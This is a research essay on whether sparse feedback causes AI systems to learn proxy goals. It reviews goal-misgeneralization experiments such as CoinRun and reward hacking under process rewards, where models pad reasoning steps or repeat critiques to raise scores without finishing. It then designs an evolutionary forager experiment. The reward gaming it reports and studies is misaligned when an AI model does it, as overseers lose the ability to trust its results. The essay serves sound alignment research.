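One researcher who had found the accounting convincing later objected that it predicts the opposite of what happens. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes brings large gains within ten. Supervised training on the model's own successful answers usually works less well, even though it provides a correction for every token.

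The proposed explanation is that supervised training teaches a model every detail of a solution, while rewards mainly teach what makes it succeed. If a correct solution of 10,000 tokens depends on one clever substitution, supervised training pushes the model to reproduce all 10,000 tokens, most of which reflect wording and layout. A pass or fail depends only on whether the solution worked. Over many attempts, such substitutions correlate with success and get reinforced, while the effects of different wording mostly cancel out. Morris and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since tiny adapters could store what the rewards taught but not what the worked solutions taught.

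The objector accepts that reinforcement learning provides few bits of feedback. It succeeds when the pretrained model needs only a few more bits of information to produce the desired behaviour, and it could not teach a language from scratch.

This suggests a difference between evolution and language models that is important for proxy goals. Pope pointed out that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to attach rewards to. A pretrained model probably has concepts for most of the objectives a developer would score. If it could pursue any of 1,000 goals it already represents, ten bits of feedback would be enough to specify one. Low-bandwidth feedback could then still select the intended goal, as long as the scores distinguish it from the other 999.

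All of the bits carry information about the score, though, which may not match what the developers want. Training can use them to select a proxy as efficiently as the intended goal if both earn the same score, or an exploit if it earns a higher one.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this problem predates reasoning models. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end.

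This is proxy-goal divergence, because the reward was correct and the agents kept their skills. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin mattered. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of test levels, versus 55.50% for a baseline agent. Much of the trained agent's success came from running into the coin by chance along the way.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, and agents became much more likely to pursue it. An agent that always ran right and collected the coin in 59% of those randomized levels would miss only about 0.8% of all available rewards, so a small difference in reward had a large effect on the goal agents learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in the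 level.

The researchers changed what the feedback could distinguish. They didn't change how often it came or how finely it was divided, and the agents still got one reward per coin. In the toy model's terms, they raised e from 0 to 0.02. With e = 0, no amount of bandwidth would have helped.

Other environments needed more variety. A mouse agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner kept heading for that corner after the cheese moved. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over larger and larger regions during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Another mouse, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, much as Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent might prefer red objects to doors.

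In a fourth environment, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal partly because the agent encountered them more often than rewards. Sparse feedback may have encouraged the agent to pursue keys as a proxy goal, but the experiment did not vary how sparse the feedback was.

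Developers can also train more often on cases that separate the intended goal from the proxy. The training method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with a proxy goal falls furthest short where the proxy fails, so it gets more of those levels. In a version of the cheese maze, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1% of the available levels separated the two goals, while agents trained on randomly sampled levels still learned the proxy.

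The CoinRun agents also show a danger of making feedback denser. Their training method used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward at every step, so the agents got feedback at every step instead of only occasionally. The critic assigned its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agents ran through it in all 114 tests, even though the critic assigned the wall a higher value than the area beyond it. The critic had learned a proxy from the reward, and the agents had learned a different proxy from the critic's estimates.

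### Rewards for every step

Developers of language models can also make feedback denser by scoring each step of an attempt. A score for the final result is an outcome reward, and scores for the steps are process rewards. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the program that checks the result is trustworthy. Process rewards usually come from another trained model, which has biases and makes mistakes.

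Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared the two on a film editor's work. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights edited movie trailers, using tools to inspect and cut the footage. It trained on 716 tasks for 50 updates, and the researchers tested it on 81 tasks from other films. Some runs used only an outcome reward. Others added a judgment of every turn, in which the model took one action, so that the training signal for turn t of attempt i was

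$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}.$$

In one version, the weight λ was 0.5 throughout, while in the other it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30. Different models judged the turns and the results. Two other runs used only token-level feedback, training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen either the reference answers or another model's suggestions.

| Training | Score on all tasks | Score on longest tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
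|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| With process rewards, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With process rewards, falling weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |
| Imitation, reference answers | 0.277 | 0.162 | 62.5 | 1.5% |
| Imitation, suggestions | 0.044 | 0.000 | 19.3 | 0.0% |

With a fixed weight, the process rewards kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The model continued gathering evidence and often didn't deliver a trailer. Each inspection looked sensible to the judge, so the model could earn process rewards without finishing.

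The same process rewards helped on the longest tasks, which took the untrained model 87 turns on average. A judge found a much more even mixture of good and bad turns in those attempts than in shorter ones. An outcome reward raises or lowers the probability of all the turns in an attempt together, so it can't separate the good from the bad. The process rewards' ability to do so outweighed the harm from unfinished attempts.

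Gernitis trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics problems and changed only the reward. With outcome rewards, accuracy rose from about 38% to 52% and stayed there. With process rewards, it peaked at around 48% and then fell to zero, for every adapter size and for full training, because the model wrote more and more reasoning steps until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. With a reward on every token for matching a stronger model, accuracy reached a stable 43%.

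The per-token reward was the densest, yet it did not cause a collapse. The process rewards failed specifically because the training program summed them over the remaining steps. If every step earns 0.8, five steps earn 4 and ten steps earn 8, so adding unnecessary steps increases the reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that other researchers identified this summation as a main cause of such hacking. Using the lowest future score instead of the sum substantially reduced the hacking. Both solutions in the example would then earn 0.8.

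Repetition can have the same effect as padding. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the process reward rose and the outcome reward fell as the model repeated identical criticisms.

None of these comparisons changed only the density of feedback. The process rewards also came from a less reliable judge than the outcome rewards, and they were given for different things. Correct rewards for every step might not have caused any of this behaviour.

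### Optimizing an imperfect scorer

Researchers have also studied how hard a model can safely optimize a single score per answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard setup in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed model in place of human judges and trained a second model, the scorer, to predict its preferences. As they optimized answers against the scorer, the fixed model's ratings first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell.

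They also varied how many preferences the scorer learned from, but found no simple law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain from optimization is at most

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K is the allowed divergence in nats, M is the number of pairwise answer comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.

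The formula combines two limits. The first is that a divergence of K nats can improve the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the scorer is. For best-of-100 sampling, K is 3.62, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard deviations. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and the scorer has no information about the rest. At best, it can find the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average.

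Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a judge of 70 billion weights and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion. The scorers learned from M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used each scorer to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts and recorded the highest true quality reached at any number of answers. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak quality, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. Increasing M 500-fold, from the bottom of the range to the top, raised √(ln M) by only 40%. The pattern held when random errors reversed about a third of the preferences.

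These results distinguish two channels that both tend to be called "feedback." The first runs from the true objective to the scorer, and each comparison sends at most one bit through it. The second runs from the scorer to the model. Widening the first channel allows more optimization before quality declines, but optimizing the model more against the scorer without widening that channel eventually makes the answers worse. Natural selection has no separate scorer, so evolution has only the second kind of channel, and it carries the true objective.

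### Mistakes that many prompts share

A scorer's mistakes can also be easier or harder for a model to exploit, even when their number and the amount of feedback stay the same. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems. A program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. At one extreme, the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and at the other, it was the same for all 64.

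The probability that an accepted answer was wrong, averaged over the problems, was 0.128 before training. After training, it was 0.025 when the wrong answers were all different and 0.160 when they were all the same. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

This happened because all the problems shared the same weights. Suppose the program accepts 57 as an answer to 6 × 8 but rejects it for every other problem. Whenever the network answers 57 to another problem, it scores below average, and training makes that answer less likely for 6 × 8 too. If the program accepts 57 for every problem, training on the other problems doesn't make it less likely. Li and colleagues confirmed this explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network, which removed the effect.

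The increase to 0.160 is less certain than the decrease to 0.025. The ten runs with a shared wrong answer ended between 0.02 and 0.56, five of them below 0.128. With larger steps, or with GRPO, shared mistakes clearly spread. The network was tiny, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training.

A problem where 57 is rejected distinguishes "answer 57" from "multiply correctly", as moving the coin distinguished "go right" from "get the coin" in the coin experiment. In both cases, a shared network lets feedback from some situations correct behaviour in others. Li and colleagues also repaired the program in two ways, each removing the same number of mistakes. Removing the shared mistake left the network 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, or 38 points with larger steps.

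### Exploitation and divergence

Denser feedback increased the exploitation of faulty scores in experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Gernitis. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it also improved the work on long tasks. None of these researchers tested whether denser feedback reduces proxy-goal divergence. Langosco and colleagues measured divergence but did not vary the density of the reward. The comparisons of process and outcome rewards did vary it, but they tested the models on tasks like those in training.

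The closest evidence is from Zhao and colleagues' run with a falling weight on process rewards. Those rewards had no influence on the last 20 updates, but the finished model still looked at 130 frames per attempt, compared with 84 for the model trained only on outcome rewards. It also wrote longer reasoning and ran into limits 20 times as often. Habits that the dense feedback had encouraged therefore persisted after it ended. These habits may have been useful, since this model had the highest overall score. They could also have been the beginnings of a proxy goal, inspecting for its own sake, that 20 updates of sparse feedback were too few to remove. A task where further inspection lowers the score could distinguish the two explanations.

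## Designing a direct test

No study of evolved rewards seems to have varied the outer loop's bandwidth while keeping the inner learner fixed, then measured the agents' goals outside training. Such a study may exist under another description, for example among comparisons of evolution strategies with gradient methods. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these three features, but they help to specify a test.

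### Close precedents

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated models that each held a set of beliefs. Every belief had a signal, which affected the model's test score, and a true value, which the test did not measure. Eicher tested combinations of selection strength and score quality (the correlation between signal and value), running each combination 50 times.

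Increasing the correlation from 0 to 1 raised the final average value from −0.03 to 0.40. It also cut the share of deceptive beliefs, those with a good signal and a negative value, from 35% to zero. Changing the selection strength moved the average value only between 0.17 and 0.23, and stronger selection mainly brought populations to a similar result sooner. In a later version with mutation, stronger selection raised test scores while true value fell slightly. However, these models did not learn and had no goals. They fell short because the score was flawed, so the experiment is about reward hacking.

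*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) did include a learner. Its simulated agents inherited one reward weight for food and another for physical effort, and every newborn learned from scratch with the same algorithm. Populations of about 130 to 150 agents evolved for 300 to 400 generations. The food weight became positive in all five runs. Effort used energy, yet its weight became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for effort helps newborns explore. It might also have evolved by drift, and five runs at one population size aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

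Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposes five experiments on learned goals. The first trains an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then tests it where they differ. Langosco and colleagues later ran this kind of test on agents trained to reach a coin or a piece of cheese. In the second, the agent sees its most recent reward, and the experimenter falsifies the reading at test time to see whether the agent pursues the reading or the original reward. The third gives agents a way to raise their reward in the next episode and tries population-based training, in which a program copies the more successful agents. The fourth would infer a language model's objective from its actions, and the fifth would check whether training on difficult cases corrects an agent's learned model of its reward.

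Hubinger suggested adding noise to the reward reading, but that changes what the agent observes. None of the five proposals varies how much information about the objective reaches the agent's parameters.

Hubinger also described a maze experiment in which a green arrow marks the exit during training but is somewhere else in a larger test maze. An agent might get lost, find the exit or go efficiently to the arrow. Only going efficiently to the arrow would be evidence of a goal other than reaching the exit. A bandwidth experiment has to distinguish lost skill from a different goal in the same way.

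### The foragers

Suppose each agent is a forager that lives alone and makes 1,000 choices, in ten seasons of 100. Each choice is between a nutritious piece of food and a worthless one. One piece is red and the other blue, and one is round and the other square. A coin toss at the agent's birth decides which shape is nutritious for its whole life, so a genome cannot encode which shape to choose. The nutritious piece is always red in ordinary seasons, but its colour is random in conflict seasons.

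The genome contains a number w between 0 and 1, which sets the reward for eating:

$$r = w\,n + (1-w)\,c.$$

Here n is 1 if the food is nutritious and 0 if it isn't, and c is 1 if the food is red and 0 if it isn't. A forager with w = 1 cares only about nutrition, and one with w = 0 cares only about colour.

Every forager uses the same inner learning rule. The forager keeps an estimate of the reward from each of the four combinations of colour and shape. All four estimates start at 1, and each meal moves the estimate for the combination eaten a tenth of the way toward the reward received. If the estimates for two pieces of food differ by Δ, the forager chooses the better-rated one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10Δ)).

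In an ordinary season, the nutritious piece gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, whatever w is, so all foragers learn the same behaviour. In a conflict season, half of the choices are between blue nutritious food, which gives a reward of w, and red worthless food, which gives 1 − w. In these cases, a forager with w above 0.5 learns to choose the blue nutritious food, and one with w below 0.5 learns to choose the red worthless food.

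Each genome also has 20 skill genes. The good version of each raises the energy from a nutritious meal by 2% without affecting the reward. A program chooses two parents for every newborn, with probability proportional to the energy they collected, and takes each gene from one of them at random. Mutation redraws w in one birth in 10,000 and changes the version of each skill gene at the same rate. Evolution starts from random genomes.

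In the final test, evolved foragers begin a new life in which all nutritious food is blue. They keep their reward but none of their learned habits, so any preference for red must come from w. A forager with w = 1 soon eats almost only nutritious food, and one with w = 0 eats almost none. Proxy-goal divergence is how much less energy a forager collects than one with the same skill genes and w = 1.

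A second version of the world delays the feeling of nutrition by 20 choices. The learning rule credits the delayed reward to whatever the forager is eating when it arrives, so a forager with w = 1 chooses correctly only about half the time, even in ordinary seasons. A forager that cares about colour does much better. In the toy model, this corresponds to a large k for the true goal. The test makes the feeling of nutrition immediate again, so any forager that cares about nutrition can act on it.

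Because foragers never meet, the experimenter can simulate thousands of lives for each of 101 values of w in advance, then draw scores for the evolving populations from the results. This saves computation and shows which w is best, much as Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search did. Knowing the best w lets the experimenter distinguish a proxy that selection favours from one that selection is too weak to remove.

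### Changing the population size

The simplest way to vary bandwidth is to change the number of foragers, using populations such as 10, 100 and 1,000. But a larger population also produces more mutations per generation and holds more variety, so it might evolve a better reward sooner even if drift were unimportant.

A second set of runs can equalize the supply of mutations. If w is redrawn in one of every 100 births in populations of 10, one of every 1,000 in populations of 100, and one of every 10,000 in populations of 1,000, each population gets a new w about once every ten generations. The mutation rates of the skill genes should scale the same way. If the results for the three sizes still differ, the difference is not due to mutation supply.

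### Adding noise to the scores

The experimenter can also multiply each forager's energy by a random factor that averages 1. Under both proportional and Boltzmann selection, this mainly increases drift, because a few lucky foragers produce many of the offspring.

The size of this effect follows from the variance in the number of times each forager becomes a parent, relative to the average. The random choice of parents contributes a variance of about 1, and a factor with standard deviation σ adds about σ². The population then drifts like one of size

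$$N_e\approx\frac{N}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

For 1,000 foragers, standard deviations of 0, 1 and 3 give effective sizes of 1,000, 500 and 100. With σ = 3, the population should drift about as much as a noise-free population of 100 foragers, but produce ten times as many mutations. Comparing these two populations is another way to separate the effect of bandwidth from that of mutation supply.

The selection rule should stay the same throughout. Noise directly weakens selection when a program keeps a fixed top percentage, so an experimenter who changed both the noise and the rule would not know which had changed the effective strength of selection.

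The noise should affect only the recorded score, after the forager's life ends, because noise during life can change what evolution favours. *How to Shift Bias* simulated 1,000 learners with inborn biases for 10,000 generations. The learners evolved stronger biases at higher noise levels, presumably because noise made learning less reliable. In *A Reexamination of Noise-Driven Robustness Evolution in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026), stronger noise slowed the improvement of the best of 300 simulated gene networks but brought the worst ones much closer to the best. Noisy food could likewise favour a reward that is easy to learn from, which would make the effect of changing bandwidth hard to separate from the effect of changing k.

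### Changing the density of feedback

Feedback density has four natural settings: survival or death, one graded score per life (the standard setting described above), a score per season, and a meta-gradient.

To give only survival-or-death feedback, the program would let every forager that collected enough energy reproduce equally. This provides at most one bit per forager, but it can select more strongly than a graded score. Suppose all foragers have the same skill genes, perfect foraging yields 1,000 units of energy, and one season in 100 is a conflict season. If we ignore mistakes made while learning, a forager that cares only about colour loses 50 units in each conflict season.

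| Rule for becoming a parent | Average disadvantage of caring only about colour |
|---|---|
| Probability proportional to energy | 0.5% |
| At least 975 units | 9.6% |
| At least 925 units | 0.4% |
| At least 500 units | Practically zero |

With the threshold at 975 units, a single conflict season is fatal, and 9.6% of lives contain at least one. The one-bit signal then selects against the proxy 19 times as strongly as the graded score does. It also changes the objective, because a forager gains nothing by collecting 1,000 units instead of 976.

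Scoring each season separately might add no information. If each season's scores determined a tenth of the parents, a forager's expected number of children would be nearly the same as if the program had used its total score. To benefit from the extra scores, the program could replace the population after every season, which would give ten rounds of selection for the same number of choices. But each forager would then live for only 100 choices and spend a larger share of its life learning. Short lives are one of the limits that can make a proxy useful, so this setting might increase k.

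Even an exact meta-gradient may be of little use to a forager that starts far from the true goal. With w = 0.1, a forager that has finished learning picks the nutritious piece in only 0.03% of conflict choices, and raising w slightly barely changes that. So the gradient could leave the taste for colour almost unchanged, while selection could remove it as soon as a mutation set w to 0.9. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter should also run selection with mutations that only change w slightly.

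Shortened meta-gradients introduce their own bias. If nutrition takes 20 choices to register and the program differentiates through only ten, the gradient includes the effect of the colour reward on learning but not that of the nutrition reward. Because there are only four estimates to track, the experimenter can avoid this bias by differentiating through all 1,000 choices.

Adding random noise to the full meta-gradient, as Zhang and colleagues did with ordinary gradients, would vary bandwidth more cleanly than switching between selection and gradients, because the objective, the learner and the update rule would stay the same at every noise level.

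### Measuring the bandwidth

These settings do not guarantee a particular bandwidth, so the experimenter has to measure it. For every setting, some populations should evolve under selection and others under the neutral control that Hledík and colleagues used. The divergence between the two groups is the information that selection has added.

The experimenter should measure bandwidth using the skill genes and leave out w. If the experimenter measured bandwidth by how far selection had shifted w, the finding that high-bandwidth populations had better values of w would be true by definition.

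The general bound limits the information that selection can add per generation to 2NC, where N is the number of foragers and C is the cost of selection. In a random starting population, the skill genes produce a C of about 0.0014 bits, so the limit is about 0.03 bits for 10 foragers, 0.3 bits for 100 and 3 bits for 1,000. The measured values will be lower. In the long run, the fixation model predicts totals of about 0.5, 17 and 20 bits for these three population sizes. Twenty bits is the most that 20 genes with two versions each can hold.

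To find the rate per generation, the experimenter should compare population averages over the first few dozen generations. Data on single foragers would miss the effect of population size. Each generation, selection raises the expected frequency of a good gene by about the same amount whatever the population's size, but the rise is easier to distinguish from drift in a large population. Hledík and colleagues also show that information about individual genotypes can briefly grow faster than the bound, which applies to whole populations.

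Two samples of 100 neutral populations will seem to differ by about 0.01 bits per gene by chance alone, so the experimenter should compare control populations with each other and subtract that difference from the one measured in the experiment.

### Equal lives and equal skill

One way to compare populations of different sizes is to give each the same number of lives, such as 100 million. A population of 10 would then evolve for 10 million generations and a population of 1,000 for 100,000. Hledík and colleagues note that larger populations in genetic algorithms require more computation, because the program has to evaluate every member. Their bound per generation is proportional to population size, so the bound per life is the same for all three sizes, as long as C is the same. If the number of lives is also the same, a difference in goals must come from how efficiently selection uses its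 information.

The experimenter should also compare populations of equal skill, since poor foraging can look like misalignment. The measure of divergence already accounts for differences in skill genes, but a population that selection has barely affected will also have a nearly random w. That randomness reflects how little the population has evolved more than the effect of narrow feedback on goals.

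Skill should be measured by the energy collected in ordinary seasons. Total training energy also depends on behaviour in conflict seasons, so matching populations on total energy would partly match them on their goals too.

Suppose that one season in 100 is a conflict season and that w can only be 0 or 1. Caring about nutrition then has an advantage of about 0.005, compared with 0.02 for a good skill gene. The fixation model predicts that, in the long run, a population of 100 will have the good version of each skill gene 98% of the time and favour nutrition 73% of the time. Unexpectedly, it predicts about the same figures for a population of 1,000 that starts with random genomes, which reaches 98% on the skill genes after about 200 generations, when about 73% of its foragers favour nutrition.

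At equal skill, the two populations have almost the same number of proxy goals, because a narrow channel weakens selection on skills and on goals in the same proportion. After equal numbers of lives, the smaller population has more proxy goals. A difference at equal skill would mean that narrow feedback harms goals more than it harms skills. The claim about bandwidth requires this effect, but nothing in the fixation model would produce it.

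### How often colour misleads

The experimenter should test every bandwidth with several frequencies of conflict. In the version with immediate nutrition and only two possible values of w, the fixation model predicts the following share of time in which a population favours colour:

| Share of conflict seasons | 10 foragers | 100 foragers | 1,000 foragers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
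| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 48% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 | 29% | 0.005% | Practically zero |

Running this simple version first would check the program, since the correct results are roughly known. With no conflict seasons, every value of w yields the same energy, so any effect of bandwidth would suggest a programming error.

A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also predicts that the effect of bandwidth depends on how often the proxy conflicts with the true goal. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that pursues only the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this one whenever α is no greater than ε. A narrower channel would probably leave a larger shortfall ε, so conflicts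 would have to be more frequent to rule out the proxy.

The accompanying experiments varied α from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the three environments, agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy unless about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough, and much longer training made the agents slightly more reliable. The agents performed well where the goals agreed and pursued the proxy successfully where they didn't, so lack of skill does not explain why they pursued the proxy. The experiments did not test different bandwidths, so a further test could vary bandwidth to show whether these thresholds move as the theorem suggests.

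### Predictions and statistics

A version with immediate nutrition and no conflicts can't test any hypothesis, because all goals earn the same score. The delayed version can, because a forager learns better from one goal than the other, even though colour and nutrition don't conflict in ordinary seasons. The table shows how divergence should change as bandwidth rises.

| Hypothesis | Delayed nutrition, no conflicts | Immediate nutrition, some conflicts, equal lives | Immediate nutrition, some conflicts, equal skill |
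|---|---|---|---|
| Less bandwidth, more divergence | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| No effect except on training time | Unchanged in long runs | Falls in short runs, unchanged in long ones | Unchanged |
| Effect only when cases separate the goals | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Opposite effect | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Fixation model, for comparison | Rises | Falls, even in long runs | Unchanged |

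The fixation model predicts that more bandwidth helps selection find whichever reward yields the most energy, and this reward depends on the forager's limits. Its predictions therefore do not match any one of the four hypotheses in every column, so an experiment that used only one column could support the wrong hypothesis.

A logistic regression can test these predictions. Let p be the probability that a population ends up favouring colour, B the logarithm of its measured bandwidth and E the share of conflict seasons:

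$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1B+b_2E+b_3BE.$$

The coefficient b₁ is the effect of bandwidth when there are no conflicts, and b₃ is how much this effect changes as conflicts become more common. In the delayed version, b₁ should be negative under the first hypothesis, zero under the second and third, and positive under the fourth. In the immediate version, b₁ should be zero because all goals are equally successful without conflicts, and b₃ should be negative under the first and third hypotheses, zero under the second in long runs, and positive under the fourth.

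Each population counts as one observation, however many foragers it contains, because its members share ancestors. This makes the number of runs important. In Kanagawa and Doya (2025), *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey evolved a reward or penalty for seeing predators. Three of the five runs mostly produced fear of predators, and the other two mostly attraction to them. Populations could also split into lineages with opposite rewards, so the experimenter should examine every forager's w and not just the average. Runs also differed in *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), where one connection in the robots' controllers evolved to strengths of 0.53, 0.31 and −0.81 in three runs.

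An experimenter would need about 110 populations of each size for a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true difference is the one predicted in the table of population sizes, 48% versus 27%. Showing that there is no effect takes more populations. If half of them favour colour at both bandwidths, about 540 per setting are needed for a 90% chance of ruling out a difference of ten percentage points. Running that many is feasible if the populations draw their scores from lives simulated in advance.

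### What the results would mean for large models

If higher bandwidth reduced divergence even at equal skill, narrow feedback would itself be a cause of proxy goals, and human evolution would be weaker evidence about AI systems that learn from much richer feedback. Those systems could still learn proxy goals, because their training may contain no cases that separate the intended goals from proxies. The result could also raise concern about reinforcement learning with one score per attempt, which may supply as few bits per update as natural selection does per generation.

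If the experiment found that bandwidth had no effect, the experimenter would first need to know that it could have detected one. A commenter on *Sticky goals*, a proposal to test whether goals survive further training, wanted separate evidence that the method could preserve anything, such as a skill. The equivalent check here is to make conflicts common. If foragers in large populations still preferred colour when one season in ten was a conflict season, something would be wrong with the simulated world or the learning rule. If they stopped preferring colour, a null result in the main experiment would remove one reason for dismissing the comparison with evolution. It would not affect Pope's objection about two levels of learning, because every forager has both levels.

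Another commenter on the same proposal expected its simple agent to reason too poorly for the hypothesis to apply. Foragers are similarly limited because they cannot understand how the program selects them. A large language model may understand its training objective and adjust its behaviour accordingly, and results from foragers cannot show how bandwidth affects a model with that ability.

If higher bandwidth increased divergence, it would probably be because the proxy helped foragers learn. The delayed version should produce this result, and removing the delay during evolution should reverse it. Whether the result applied to a large model would depend on the model's own limits, although a model might also keep a proxy it acquired before outgrowing them.

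The foragers are also much smaller than a language model, which limits what they can show about one. A forager's entire goal is one number, stored in a known place where the program can read it. A language model's goals, if it has any, are spread over billions of weights that also store its skills, so better feedback could change both at once. Developers also usually train a model's weights directly, without first evolving a reward for it to learn from.

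An intermediate experiment could train the same network on the coin game with exact gradients, with several levels of noise added to the gradients, and with evolution strategies of different population sizes. The coin would be in a random place in 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end of the level without the coin, so the experimenter could use their measurements to distinguish lost skill from a different goal. The networks would still be small, but their goals and skills would share weights, as they do in a language model.
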